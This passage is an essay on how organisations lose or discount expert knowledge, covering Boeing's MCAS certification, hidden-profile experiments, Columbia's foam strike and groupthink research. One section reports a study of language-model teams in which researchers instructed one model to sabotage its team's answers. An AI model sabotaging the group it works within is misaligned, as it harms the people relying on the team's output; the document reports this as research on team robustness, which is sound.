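Boeing had evidence almost from the start against the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. In November 2012, an engineer reported on simulator sessions in which two Boeing test pilots dealt with a runaway stabilizer during a steep turn. One, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether pilots who were trained and knew about the system would respond fast enough, or whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating to catastrophic because some would not.

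Boeing left the rating at hazardous. Between 2015 and 2018, six versions of an internal document on MCAS described a four-second reaction as typical and recorded that one of more than ten seconds had been catastrophic. With data from only two pilots, one fast and one slow, Boeing had little reason to treat the fast reaction as typical, especially since both were test pilots.

The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. Boeing made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but didn't simulate the fault that would trigger MCAS. In flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment considered how all these warnings together would affect pilots. Unlike the test pilots, an airline crew would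 first have to work out that the stabilizer was the problem.

Three crews faced this failure, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told them to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The next day's crew did not know about this, because the earlier captain had not mentioned the switches in the maintenance log. On their flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and they countered nearly every push until the last few.

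The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and appear to have used them, but the nose was still too heavy. Power to the stabilizer appears from the flight data to have been on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt drew the same conclusion about the two crashes and pointed out that the pilots had faced several alarms at once. The NTSB stressed that it was leaving any judgment of the pilots to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. Even if some pilots made mistakes, Boeing's safety case had depended on pilots not making them.

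### Good questions and reassuring answers

Several people at Boeing did question MCAS. In December 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. The same engineer recommended filing a formal problem report, and one of the test pilots filed one.

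Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague answered that MCAS "shuts down immediately". This was false, but it seems to have been an honest mistake. Another colleague doubted that the repeated activations were a safety issue unless a pilot fought MCAS and gradually ended up with the stabilizer far out of position, which is what happened on both flights.

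At a meeting on 22 June 2016, the group decided that a false reading did not require a redesign. It reasoned that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting to the failure, and that MCAS was "small in comparison". But in a real cockpit, the stick shaker would further distract the crew from the stabilizer. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. They recorded their reasons in an email but not in the formal certification documents.

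Boeing later told the House committee that technical experts and pilots had used their "collective expertise" to conclude that crews could manage the condition with familiar techniques. Test pilots are experts in handling aircraft, so it was sensible for engineers to ask them about flying, but how an ordinary crew would interpret a sudden burst of alarms is partly a question for human-factors specialists. The joint review found that Boeing had not identified MCAS as subject to the FAA's rule on equipment that crews use. As a result, nobody designed human-factors tests for it. The FAA had very few human-factors specialists on its certification staff.

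### The morning of 30 March 2016

The leaders of Boeing's MAX programme approved the MCAS redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, emailed an FAA official to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This was a fair description of MCAS before the redesign. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed to the removal.

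The House committee could not establish whether Forkner was also unaware of the redesign. If so, he was passing on an assumption that had become outdated that morning. The two most senior people on the programme, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, told the committee that Forkner's team should have heard about the redesign, but neither was sure that anyone had told the team.

Removing MCAS from the manual also weakened the basis for the hazard rating, because the engineer who asked about reaction times in 2012 had assumed that pilots would know about the system. Now most pilots could not know it existed, and the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need could not properly assess how it would affect them. The safety ratings relied on capable, trained pilots, but the people responsible for training saw no need to tell pilots about a system they thought would almost never operate.

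| Who | What they relied on | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Teal, the chief project engineer, who approved MCAS | Boeing's engineers | MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot's slow reaction had been catastrophic |
| The FAA official who approved the change to the manual | Forkner's description | Boeing had just expanded MCAS |
| The FAA's technical staff | Boeing's certification documents | Key details of MCAS's sensor inputs and the limits of its power |
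| Most MAX pilots | The manual | MCAS existed |

Teal's ignorance is the most surprising. He was responsible for the aircraft's design, testing and certification, and was one of the few people whose job covered all the departments involved. But the aircraft's engineers reported to the heads of their own specialities. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me", he told the committee. He could not have checked every system himself, and it was reasonable to leave the control calculations to specialists, but he needed no expertise in control software to ask how many sensors a system used and what would happen if one failed.

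### When the regulator's checkers work for the manufacturer

The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, as Downer's account of the 747-400 showed. For the MAX, it delegated work to a whole organization within Boeing, whose authorized representatives approved documents on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The joint review counted about 1,500 people in this organization. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

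The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. It had intended to keep the approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a related analysis of the flight computers because some information needed correcting, but authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

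Even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to understand MCAS from the paperwork. Boeing had spread the description over several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737, and had not updated some of them to describe the low-speed version. Boeing kept the details of the hazard assessment, including important assumptions, in internal documents and gave the FAA only a summary. Briefings on MCAS went to different FAA groups that had little contact with one another.

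The four-second assumption was even harder to catch because Boeing had taken it from FAA guidance. An FAA engineer who came across it in Boeing's analysis would have recognized the agency's own figure. Boeing and the FAA agreed about how fast pilots react, but their agreement was very weak evidence for the figure because both relied on the same guidance and neither had tested it.

The joint reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That may be true of the single sensor, but it is more doubtful for the four-second figure, because that figure came from the FAA and some FAA engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX. Identifying MCAS as new would have helped most. The reviewers thought the FAA would then probably have required an issue paper, a formal analysis of an unusual feature, and that the paper would probably have shown that the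 stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

Delegation also depends on Boeing's representatives being willing to tell the FAA what they know. At least four of them prepared, reviewed, approved or received the documents that recorded the ten-second reaction. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about it. Representatives were supposed to try to resolve any difficulty inside Boeing's organization first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly about technical methods, but they then had to submit a summary of the conversation.

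The joint review also found signs of undue pressure on these engineers. The FAA's oversight office had interviewed them and issued a formal finding about the pressure, which required corrective action. Such pressure undermines delegation more than a staff shortage does, because a small FAA office can manage if Boeing's representatives report their doubts but is unlikely to discover doubts they keep to themselves.

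After the Lion Air crash, the FAA office reviewed how it had certified MCAS. Its draft report identified gaps in what Boeing had told the office, but no "noncompliances".

### Honest reliance, commercial pressure or concealment

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the committee's five main factors. If people honestly deferred to one another, they needed better ways to test what they passed on, but such tests might have made little difference if people were under pressure or hiding something.

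Good evidence suggests that Boeing's departments relied on each other's assumptions in good faith. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. Engineers put their worries in writing, and colleagues answered with reasons, though often bad ones. Teal's ignorance, if he was telling the truth about it, also counts against the idea that the programme's leaders knew how dangerous MCAS was and covered it up.

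Boeing also worked hard to make MCAS seem unimportant, which honest reliance does not explain. One of its main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. In May 2013 Teal listed the training effects of adding MCAS among the programme's open risks. That month, Boeing staff discussed dropping the name, arguing that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". One of them wrote that emphasizing MCAS as new could mean "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name only inside Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to this plan.

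The record of the meeting is strong evidence of commercial pressure and the best evidence of concealment. It shows a plan to downplay MCAS, but nothing in it suggests that those present thought the system was dangerous. Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. It also said that it had told regulators about the low-speed version and that FAA staff had seen it operate on test flights. Boeing had described the earlier version to Southwest Airlines in 2014. The House committee accepted that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, and said it was difficult to know whether Boeing's silence about the test results and its changes to the manual were deceptive or just poor judgement.

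Commercial pressure and honest reliance on other departments' assumptions probably reinforced each other. An engineer who believes that pilots will correct a fault in four seconds can, in good faith, leave that fault out of the manual. And if the company badly wants to avoid simulator training, few people will volunteer to check whether four seconds is realistic.

The case that Boeing concealed a problem is stronger for another part of the MAX, an alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's supplier had written the software so that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of the fleet lacked. Boeing tested the software in 2015 and missed the problem. It knew by August 2017 but put off the repair until 2020, with an authorized representative's consent. It prepared a notice for the airlines and never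 sent it. In August 2018, two months before the crash, Boeing produced a manual for Lion Air that described the alert as if it worked.

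## Knowledge that does not reach the decision: experiments and the loss of Columbia

Boeing had a record of a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to react, but the chief engineer who approved MCAS had never heard of it. Organizations often have a fact that would change a decision and then decide without it. Deference is one cause, as when the operations lead kept quiet about the fitting. But groups also fail to use facts their members know when no member is an expert and nobody is deferring.

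### A choice that only the whole group can see

In the classic demonstration, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students met in groups of four to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 facts, which other students had rated beforehand as good, bad or neutral. All three candidates had four bad points, but A had eight good ones, while B and C had only four each.

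In 18 groups, every member read all the facts, and 15 groups (83%) chose A. In another 38 groups, the experimenters divided the facts so that A looked worse than he was. In one version, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. B therefore looked better to each member, although the four members together had all the facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Only 7 of the 38 groups (18%) chose A, and each of those seven included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

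Discussion did not help, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. In the version that favoured B, support for A fell from 25% of students before the discussion to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start, so in a second version they split the early support between B and C, but those groups did no better.

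Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up unless all four leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. On average, the group hears about 2.4 of A's eight good points and three of his four bad ones, but three of B's good points and 1.2 of his bad ones. The discussion would favour B even if every member spoke honestly and equally often. Stasser and Titus think people's preferences make this worse, because members tend to remember and argue for whatever supports the candidate they already like.

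### What 65 experiments found

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two more results from the meta-analysis. The quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how much the group pooled the facts that only one member held, but at only 0.25 with how much it concentrated its discussion on those facts.

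Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in decision quality that each accounts for, about 31% and 6%. Whether a fact comes up at all seems to matter more than how long people discuss it. But these are correlations, and groups that reason well may also share more information.

Telling everyone a fact may not change the decision. *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, describes an experiment in which people first read misleading information about job candidates and then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. They seem to have judged the later facts by the opinion they had formed from the first ones.

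Nicholson and colleagues describe another experiment that bears more directly on deference. Some participants heard their fellow group members' supposed preferences, which the experimenters had invented. Only 28% of these participants found the best option, compared with 61% of those who heard no preferences. Hearing others' preferences apparently made people pay less attention to the facts, even when one of the invented preferences was correct.

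In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave all members the same goals and paid them for good decisions. Most groups still chose the inferior option, so selfishness does not explain these failures.

The experiments do not show how often real teams fail, because the experimenters arranged the facts so that the knowledge everyone shared favored the wrong choice. In most meetings, shared knowledge is presumably a fair guide. But a hidden profile is more likely in a review that spans several fields, because the company invites each person for knowledge the others lack.

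### Telling the group who knows what

If group members don't know who holds which facts, they don't know whom to ask. Stasser et al. (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had only some of the critical clues. Groups that learned who had extra information about each suspect mentioned more of the unshared clues and identified the murderer more often. Telling each member privately that they would receive extra clues about one suspect did not have this effect, because the others still didn't know whom to expect those clues from.

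A later experiment, which its researchers describe on Social Science Space, varied how many group members knew beforehand which of them was the expert. Groups discussed the information that only the expert had much more thoroughly when a majority knew who the expert was than when half or fewer did.

Colleagues in a company already know roughly who knows what from job titles, which should give them an advantage over groups of students. But a title indicates only what someone is supposed to know. At the launch review, everyone would have looked to the structures engineer for facts about the tank, but the operations lead knew about the fitting.

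Pressure can also make teams use their experts badly. In *Performance Pressure as a Double-edged Sword*, Heidi Gardner of Harvard Business School studied 78 audit and consulting teams at two global firms. Pressure made teams more eager to do well, but her surveys showed that as it increased, members relied too much on general expertise and discounted expertise specific to the problem, which made their work worse. According to a CBS News report on an earlier version of the research, teams with a lot at stake default to the opinions of high-status members.

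General expertise differs from status, but the two often go together. A senior partner usually has plenty of both but may know little about a particular client. The finding comes from audit teams rather than teams that build risky technology, and a survey can only show how people remember using one another's knowledge. It is still worrying for risky projects, because the decisions made under the most pressure are often the ones that most need a specialist.

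### Structural secrecy

Members of the experimental groups sat in one room, but in a large organization a fact may have to pass through several offices before it reaches anyone who can act on it. Diane Vaughan, whose study of Challenger introduced the idea of the normalization of deviance, calls the resulting loss of information structural secrecy, though it can happen without anyone hiding anything. Specialists work in separate groups and write in their own technical language. Managers at each level summarize what they hear for the level above, keeping the conclusion and leaving out most of the doubts. Top officials may therefore read everything they receive without learning what their own engineers know.

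Structural secrecy makes deference risky even when the specialist is honest and skilled. A manager who believes she is deferring to an engineer may be deferring to the third summary of what the engineer wrote.

### Gogoll's three barriers

Gogoll's example is a software developer who knew that a system kept data for 72 hours after its deletion. He divides the problem into three barriers. His subject is ethical problems in software, but most of his argument applies equally well to safety.

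The first barrier is that the knowledge is dispersed, so no one person has all of it. In his main example, a data engineer at an insurance company notices that a pricing system converts customers' addresses into information about their neighbourhoods, which closely tracks race and income. The actuaries know the system sets prices for health and life insurance, the lawyers know the law forbids using race, and the marketing team knows the company has publicly promised fairness.

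The second is that people fail to see the significance of what they know. The data engineer sees the neighbourhood information as just a feature that improves predictions, and this description satisfies her, so she has no reason to look for another. Gogoll suspects that experience can make this worse, because a senior engineer has spent years sorting problems into the same technical categories.

The third barrier is credibility attenuation, which means that a warning carries less weight outside the speaker's own field. Suppose the engineer does see the problem and reports it. Her manager may ask her to measure the effect, which turns an objection to the design into a technical task. He may refer the matter to the lawyers, who don't understand the system and advise caution. Or he may tell her that pricing is not her concern. After a few such answers, she and her colleagues may stop raising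 such problems. Hybrid judgements are especially likely to be discounted, because the company treats her as an authority on the data but not on how its use affects customers.

Gogoll argues that training, review boards and reporting channels each address at most one barrier, so none of them can close the gap alone. He illustrates the gap with a decision that raises ten ethical issues. Someone in the company is in a position to see six of them, people recognize three, and one affects the decision. He also claims that removing one barrier alone brings "no net improvement", but this is inconsistent with his own numbers. If the same fraction of issues still passes each remaining barrier, removing one barrier has the following results.

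| Barrier the company removes | Issues someone can see | Issues people recognize | Issues that affect the decision | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 | 90% |
| Dispersal only | 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 83% |
| Failure to see significance only | 6 | 6 | 2 | 80% |
| Credibility attenuation only | 6 | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| The last two together | 6 | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

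Each remedy helps on its own. In this example, giving more credit to warnings helps most, because most of the recognized issues are lost when warnings get too little credit. But no single remedy removes all three barriers.

Gogoll's argument is still theoretical, and he has no data of his own to support the numbers. A company could test it by planting a known set of problems in several comparable projects. Some teams would get training in what to look for, some a new reporting channel, some regular meetings between departments, and others a combination. Researchers would then count how many problems people noticed, raised and got fixed. If Gogoll's strong claim is right, teams with a single remedy should do no better than teams with none. The murder mystery experiment is some evidence against that claim, because announcing who had which clues was a single change and it worked. But the participants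 all understood what a clue was, and there was no manager inclined to dismiss one.

### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam the size of a suitcase came off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. The foam broke a hole in one of the carbon panels that protected the wing from the heat of re-entry. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the wing from inside. The shuttle broke up over Texas, and all seven crew members died.

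The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August. It found that people at NASA had seen the strike the day after launch and that engineers had tried for days to find out how bad the damage was.

Some knowledge was lost long before the launch. The shuttle's design rules did not allow foam to hit the orbiter, but the board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Vaughan, in her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, a collection on the agency's accidents, explains how this came to seem harmless. When a flight with little or no damage followed one with damage, engineers thought they had solved the problem. Unusually bad incidents seemed unlikely to happen again. Eventually foam strikes became so common that they seemed to show the shuttle was working as expected.

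This resembles the history of Challenger's seals, except that engineers had written anxious memos about the seals, and Vaughan found no similar memos about the foam. The designers had expected minor damage to the heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for repairs, so NASA treated foam as a maintenance problem from the first flight in 1981. In Gogoll's terms, the knowledge was widely available but people failed to see its significance. Ron Dittemore, who managed the shuttle programme, said "We were comfortable with it," and even a few days after the accident he held up a piece of foam and doubted that it was the cause.

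The board's report supports Vaughan's account, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because she worked on the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter that compares Columbia with Challenger.

### A model far outside its tests

No camera had a clear view of where the foam struck. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage, and Boeing engineers used a model called Crater to predict how deeply debris would dig into a tile. In their own slides, the engineers gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, which was 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the pieces used in the model's tests.

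Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the tile. The engineers did not accept this result. They considered it pessimistic because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. That correction was reasonable for small debris, but nobody had evidence that it held for a piece 640 times as large.

According to the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, the historian Alexander Brown argues that the engineers were unaware of Crater's limits because a computer now did the calculations out of sight. This is slightly too strong, since they had written the difference in size on a slide, but they seem not to have understood how much it undermined the result. The Boeing engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to this case, but he did not consult the more experienced users at Boeing's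 office in California.

Crater dealt only with tiles, so the engineers assessed the carbon panels separately, using results from tests with ice. Those tests suggested that debris would break through a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. The engineers estimated that the foam might have struck at up to 21 degrees, but they judged that the panel would hold because foam is lighter than ice. In July 2003 the board's investigators fired a piece of foam at a real panel at about 530 miles per hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

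### The pictures nobody took

The Debris Assessment Team's engineers knew their estimates were uncertain, and they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board counted three separate requests for pictures. The specialists who examined the launch films made the first the day after launch. On 21 January a contractor's manager made another, and Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the team, emailed a third to his own department.

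Two managers then contacted the Defense Department, which began looking into what it could do. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, heard about these enquiries on 22 January. She asked other managers whether anybody had a formal requirement for pictures, found none, and stopped the effort. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, which wanted the pictures.

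Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department rather than through the managers running the flight. The board thought that this made the request look to the managers like something of interest to engineers rather than something the mission needed. This is a clear case of credibility attenuation. The people analysing the damage had judged that they could not finish without a picture, but by the time the request reached the person who could grant it, the question had become whether the right office had filled in the right requirement.

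The engineers heard that they had to show a "mandatory" need, but nobody told them what would count as one. They would have needed the pictures to prove that the damage was dangerous enough to justify taking them. The board noted that this reversed the usual burden of proof, as had happened on the night before Challenger's launch. Rocha wrote a much more forceful email, calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it.

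Managers were the right people to decide whether to use part of the mission for photography, but they should have deferred to the engineers on whether the damage could be assessed without a photograph, because that was an engineering question. Taking a picture would also have been a small disruption compared with the possible loss of the shuttle and its crew.

### An expert on tiles

The same managers deferred too readily to Calvin Schomburg, a NASA engineer with long experience of the shuttle's tiles, who told colleagues during the flight that the foam strike was not a danger. The managers regarded him as an expert on the whole system that protected the shuttle from heat. But he was not an expert on the carbon panels, and the first analyses had already suggested that the foam might have hit one. The board found that neither he nor the managers clearly distinguished between tiles and panels,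 so nobody questioned whether his expertise covered both.

Schomburg was probably right about tiles, but he made an error much like that of the drilling supervisor on the Deepwater Horizon. His view spread easily because it was reassuring, while the engineers' doubts had to meet a standard that nobody had defined.

On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the flight. The team had found no threat to the shuttle's safe return, but that conclusion depended on many uncertain assumptions, including where the foam had struck. McCormack passed on the conclusion to the Mission Management Team later that morning, and the managers did not explore the uncertainties behind it. The engineers had reached their conclusion without the pictures they wanted, and the managers could then treat it as a sign that the pictures had not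 been needed. McCormack concealed nothing, but the managers still came away much more confident than the analysis justified, which makes this a simple case of structural secrecy.

Ham had said a few days earlier that there was not much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight. If that were true, pictures would have been of little use. But the board asked NASA to study what might have been possible, and NASA concluded that if managers had learned about the hole early enough, they might have been able to send the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew before Columbia ran out of supplies. The rescue would have been difficult and dangerous. Pictures might not have shown the hole, but the crew could have gone outside to inspect the wing. Judging whether anything could be done also required several kinds of specialist, and nobody had asked them.

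### Teams that average their experts away

Getting a specialist to share what they know is of little use if the group then gives it the same weight as everyone else's guesses. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) shows this failure unusually clearly, in experiments where teams of four language models solved problems by discussion. In one task, which psychologists have long used with people, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. The researchers gave one model the reasoning behind NASA's ranking and told the others which model was the expert.

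On the Moon task, the teams' rankings contained 82% more error than the expert's ranking alone, and on a similar task about a fire at sea they contained 59% more. Telling the teams who the expert was made no clear difference on either task. In one discussion on the Moon task, the expert said a portable heater should not move up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another model acknowledged the point about temperature but still proposed moving the heater up as a compromise. Teams of eight did worse than teams of four, and teams of two did best.

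On two of the three tasks of this kind, teams whose members gave way to the expert more often had smaller errors, and teams that compromised more often had larger ones. Pappu and colleagues present this as support for deferring fully to an expert rather than treating the expert's opinion as evidence. But the teams' mistake was to treat unequal opinions as equal, and treating an opinion as evidence doesn't require that. The manager who weighed both opinions about the tank gave the structures engineer's far more influence than the operations lead's. When a model's teammate is known to have NASA's answers, the model should give its own guess almost no weight, so weighing the opinions produces practically the same ranking as full deference.

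The paper's claim that teams fall short "even when explicitly told who the expert is" also needs qualifying. The survival tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that are now well out of date. In a second set of experiments, teams that included much stronger models answered exam questions in five subject tests, and the best member could change from question to question. Teams that did not know who was best scored 6% to 41% below what they would have achieved by always following the best member for each question. When the researchers told them who that was, they beat the best single model on four of the five tests but still fell short of that score.

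A third task was a version of the student president problem. When each model held the hidden facts about one candidate, telling the team which model knew about which candidate reduced its excess error from 66% to 17%. The margins of error are wide, but this is consistent with the murder mystery result. Groups of AI models also have trouble bringing out what each member knows. *Consilience* (2026) reports that they repeat many of the mistakes of human groups on a test of 65 hidden-profile tasks.

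People may be better than these models at following an expert. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams generally matched their best member once they knew who it was. Those teams were solving puzzles with a known answer, and the expert had no superiors in the room.

One advantage of compromise was that it seemed to protect teams from sabotage. When the researchers told one model to sabotage its team and gave it the worst possible ranking, the team's performance barely suffered, perhaps because the other members diluted the bad advice just as they had diluted the good. A team that always follows its expert lacks this protection if the expert is dishonest, or is mistaken about something like a bladder effect.

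## How groupthink, obedience and fear of speaking up differ from deference

The operations lead kept quiet about the leaking fitting because she had come to believe the structures engineer. People also keep quiet because they don't want to disrupt a group's agreement, because someone with the authority to decide has decided, or because they are afraid of what will happen if they speak. All of these look the same to whoever is running the meeting, but they need different remedies. Promising not to punish objectors won't draw an objection from a reviewer who no longer has one. Urging people to think for themselves won't help an engineer who has already done so but is worried about her job.

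### Janis and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis wondered how President Kennedy and his very able advisers could have approved the plan. His answer was groupthink, in which members of a close group want to agree so much that they fail to appraise the alternatives realistically.

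Janis eventually named seven conditions that make groupthink likely. The members are close-knit, think alike and have little contact with outsiders. Their leader pushes a favoured option, and they have no methodical way of comparing it with the alternatives. They are under stress from an outside threat and have low self-esteem. Janis thought closeness mattered most.

He also listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who voices one, so everybody seems to agree. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

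Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, fits several of these. He argued against the invasion in memos to the president but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, whom Janis counted as a mindguard, had taken him aside and told him that the president's mind was made up. But Schlesinger never stopped thinking the plan was bad, so the group's agreement had distorted only what he said. The president's problem may have been closer to deference, since he had relied on the CIA and the military chiefs and afterwards blamed himself for depending on experts.

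Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy and several of the same advisers weighed their options carefully. This suggests that how the group worked mattered more than who was in it, though by then they had also learned from the failed invasion.

### Testing the theory on history

Janis relied on case studies and apparently considered experiments sterile and artificial, according to an article in The Psychologist. Case studies are vulnerable to hindsight, because someone who already knows that a decision ended in disaster will find faults in how people made it.

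*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews later research that tried to be stricter. In 1979 Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by the leaders in five of Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases talked about the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more than leaders in the others, as Janis would have predicted, but they were no harsher about their opponents.

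In 1992, Tetlock and four colleagues ran a much more extensive test, using historians' accounts of ten decisions. For each account, they sorted a standard set of statements about group behaviour by how well each statement fitted, then compared the results with the pattern expected from an ideal case of groupthink. All seven of Janis's main cases came out as he had classified them, and Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler fitted the groupthink pattern, as Janis had suspected. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not. This is reassuring because it shows that the method did not label every fiasco as groupthink, but the historians still knew how each decision had turned out.

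The same study found that the drive for agreement was strongly linked to faults in a group's structure and procedures, but only weakly to closeness and stress. Clark McCauley had reached a similar conclusion after examining eight decisions, all by close-knit groups. He judged that six involved groupthink, so closeness could not explain why the other two did not.

Janis seems to have assumed that group members were usually persuaded. McCauley thought this was true of four of the six groupthink decisions, but that in the other two, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, people had agreed in public without agreeing in private. So even the Bay of Pigs, Janis's main case, may have involved a good deal of ordinary compliance.

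### Testing it in the laboratory

Esser found only 11 laboratory studies of groupthink from 25 years of research. In one of the first, by Matie Flowers in 1977, people played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and a trained leader either pushed a solution or encouraged discussion. Groups whose leader pushed a solution proposed fewer solutions and mentioned fewer facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference to either result.

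In a 1985 experiment, Carrie Leana asked groups to decide the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Members of close-knit groups held back their views less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis expected. When a directive leader announced a preferred solution early, groups tended to accept it, but their members expressed less private agreement with it than members of groups whose leaders encouraged participation. An observer who heard only the group's decision would have thought the leader had persuaded them.

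A 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between a group's closeness and the quality of its decisions. It found hints, though, that closeness may hurt decisions in large groups whose members are held together by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task.

The symptoms of groupthink are also hard to measure. One commercial questionnaire has 40 questions, five for each of the eight symptoms. If the five questions measured the same thing, people's answers to them would rise and fall together, and the reliability score would be close to 1. Among 284 people, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, which is too low to tell whether a particular group has a given symptom.

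### Which parts survive

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, count fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink, one of the best-known ideas in social science. They distinguish three versions of the theory. Groupthink might require all the conditions Janis proposed, grow stronger with each added condition, or have effects that depend on which conditions are present. They say no published study supports either of the first two versions. They also find it ironic that so many textbooks present groupthink as established fact, since the theory warns against uncritical agreement.

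Esser is less critical. He thinks it is too early to say whether the theory is valid, and that its main value has been the ideas it prompted. Robert Baron concluded in a 2005 review, which Rose (2011) discusses in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis supposed. If Baron is right, a weekly design meeting may be as vulnerable as a war cabinet, and a manager cannot rule out groupthink just because his team is neither close nor in a crisis. But if groupthink is that common, its presence also explains less about why any one disaster happened.

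The best-supported part of groupthink theory is about leaders. Four laboratory studies found that a leader who dominates or pushes a solution narrows the discussion, and a fifth gave mixed results. There is also some evidence that poor procedures contribute to groupthink. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met five of Janis's seven conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, and the researchers who studied it gave most of the credit to its methodical procedure. There is much less evidence that groupthink is more likely when colleagues like one another.

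### Was Challenger a case of groupthink?

Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck thought the decision to launch Challenger was a case of groupthink. In 1991 they applied Janis's lists of conditions and symptoms to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident. They found a close, insulated group, a leader who pushed his own preference, and all eight symptoms. Esser later found only five symptoms in the same report, with no evidence that the group thought itself invulnerable, took its own morality for granted or stereotyped its opponents. The checklist is hard to trust much when two careful readings of the same report disagree about three of its eight symptoms.

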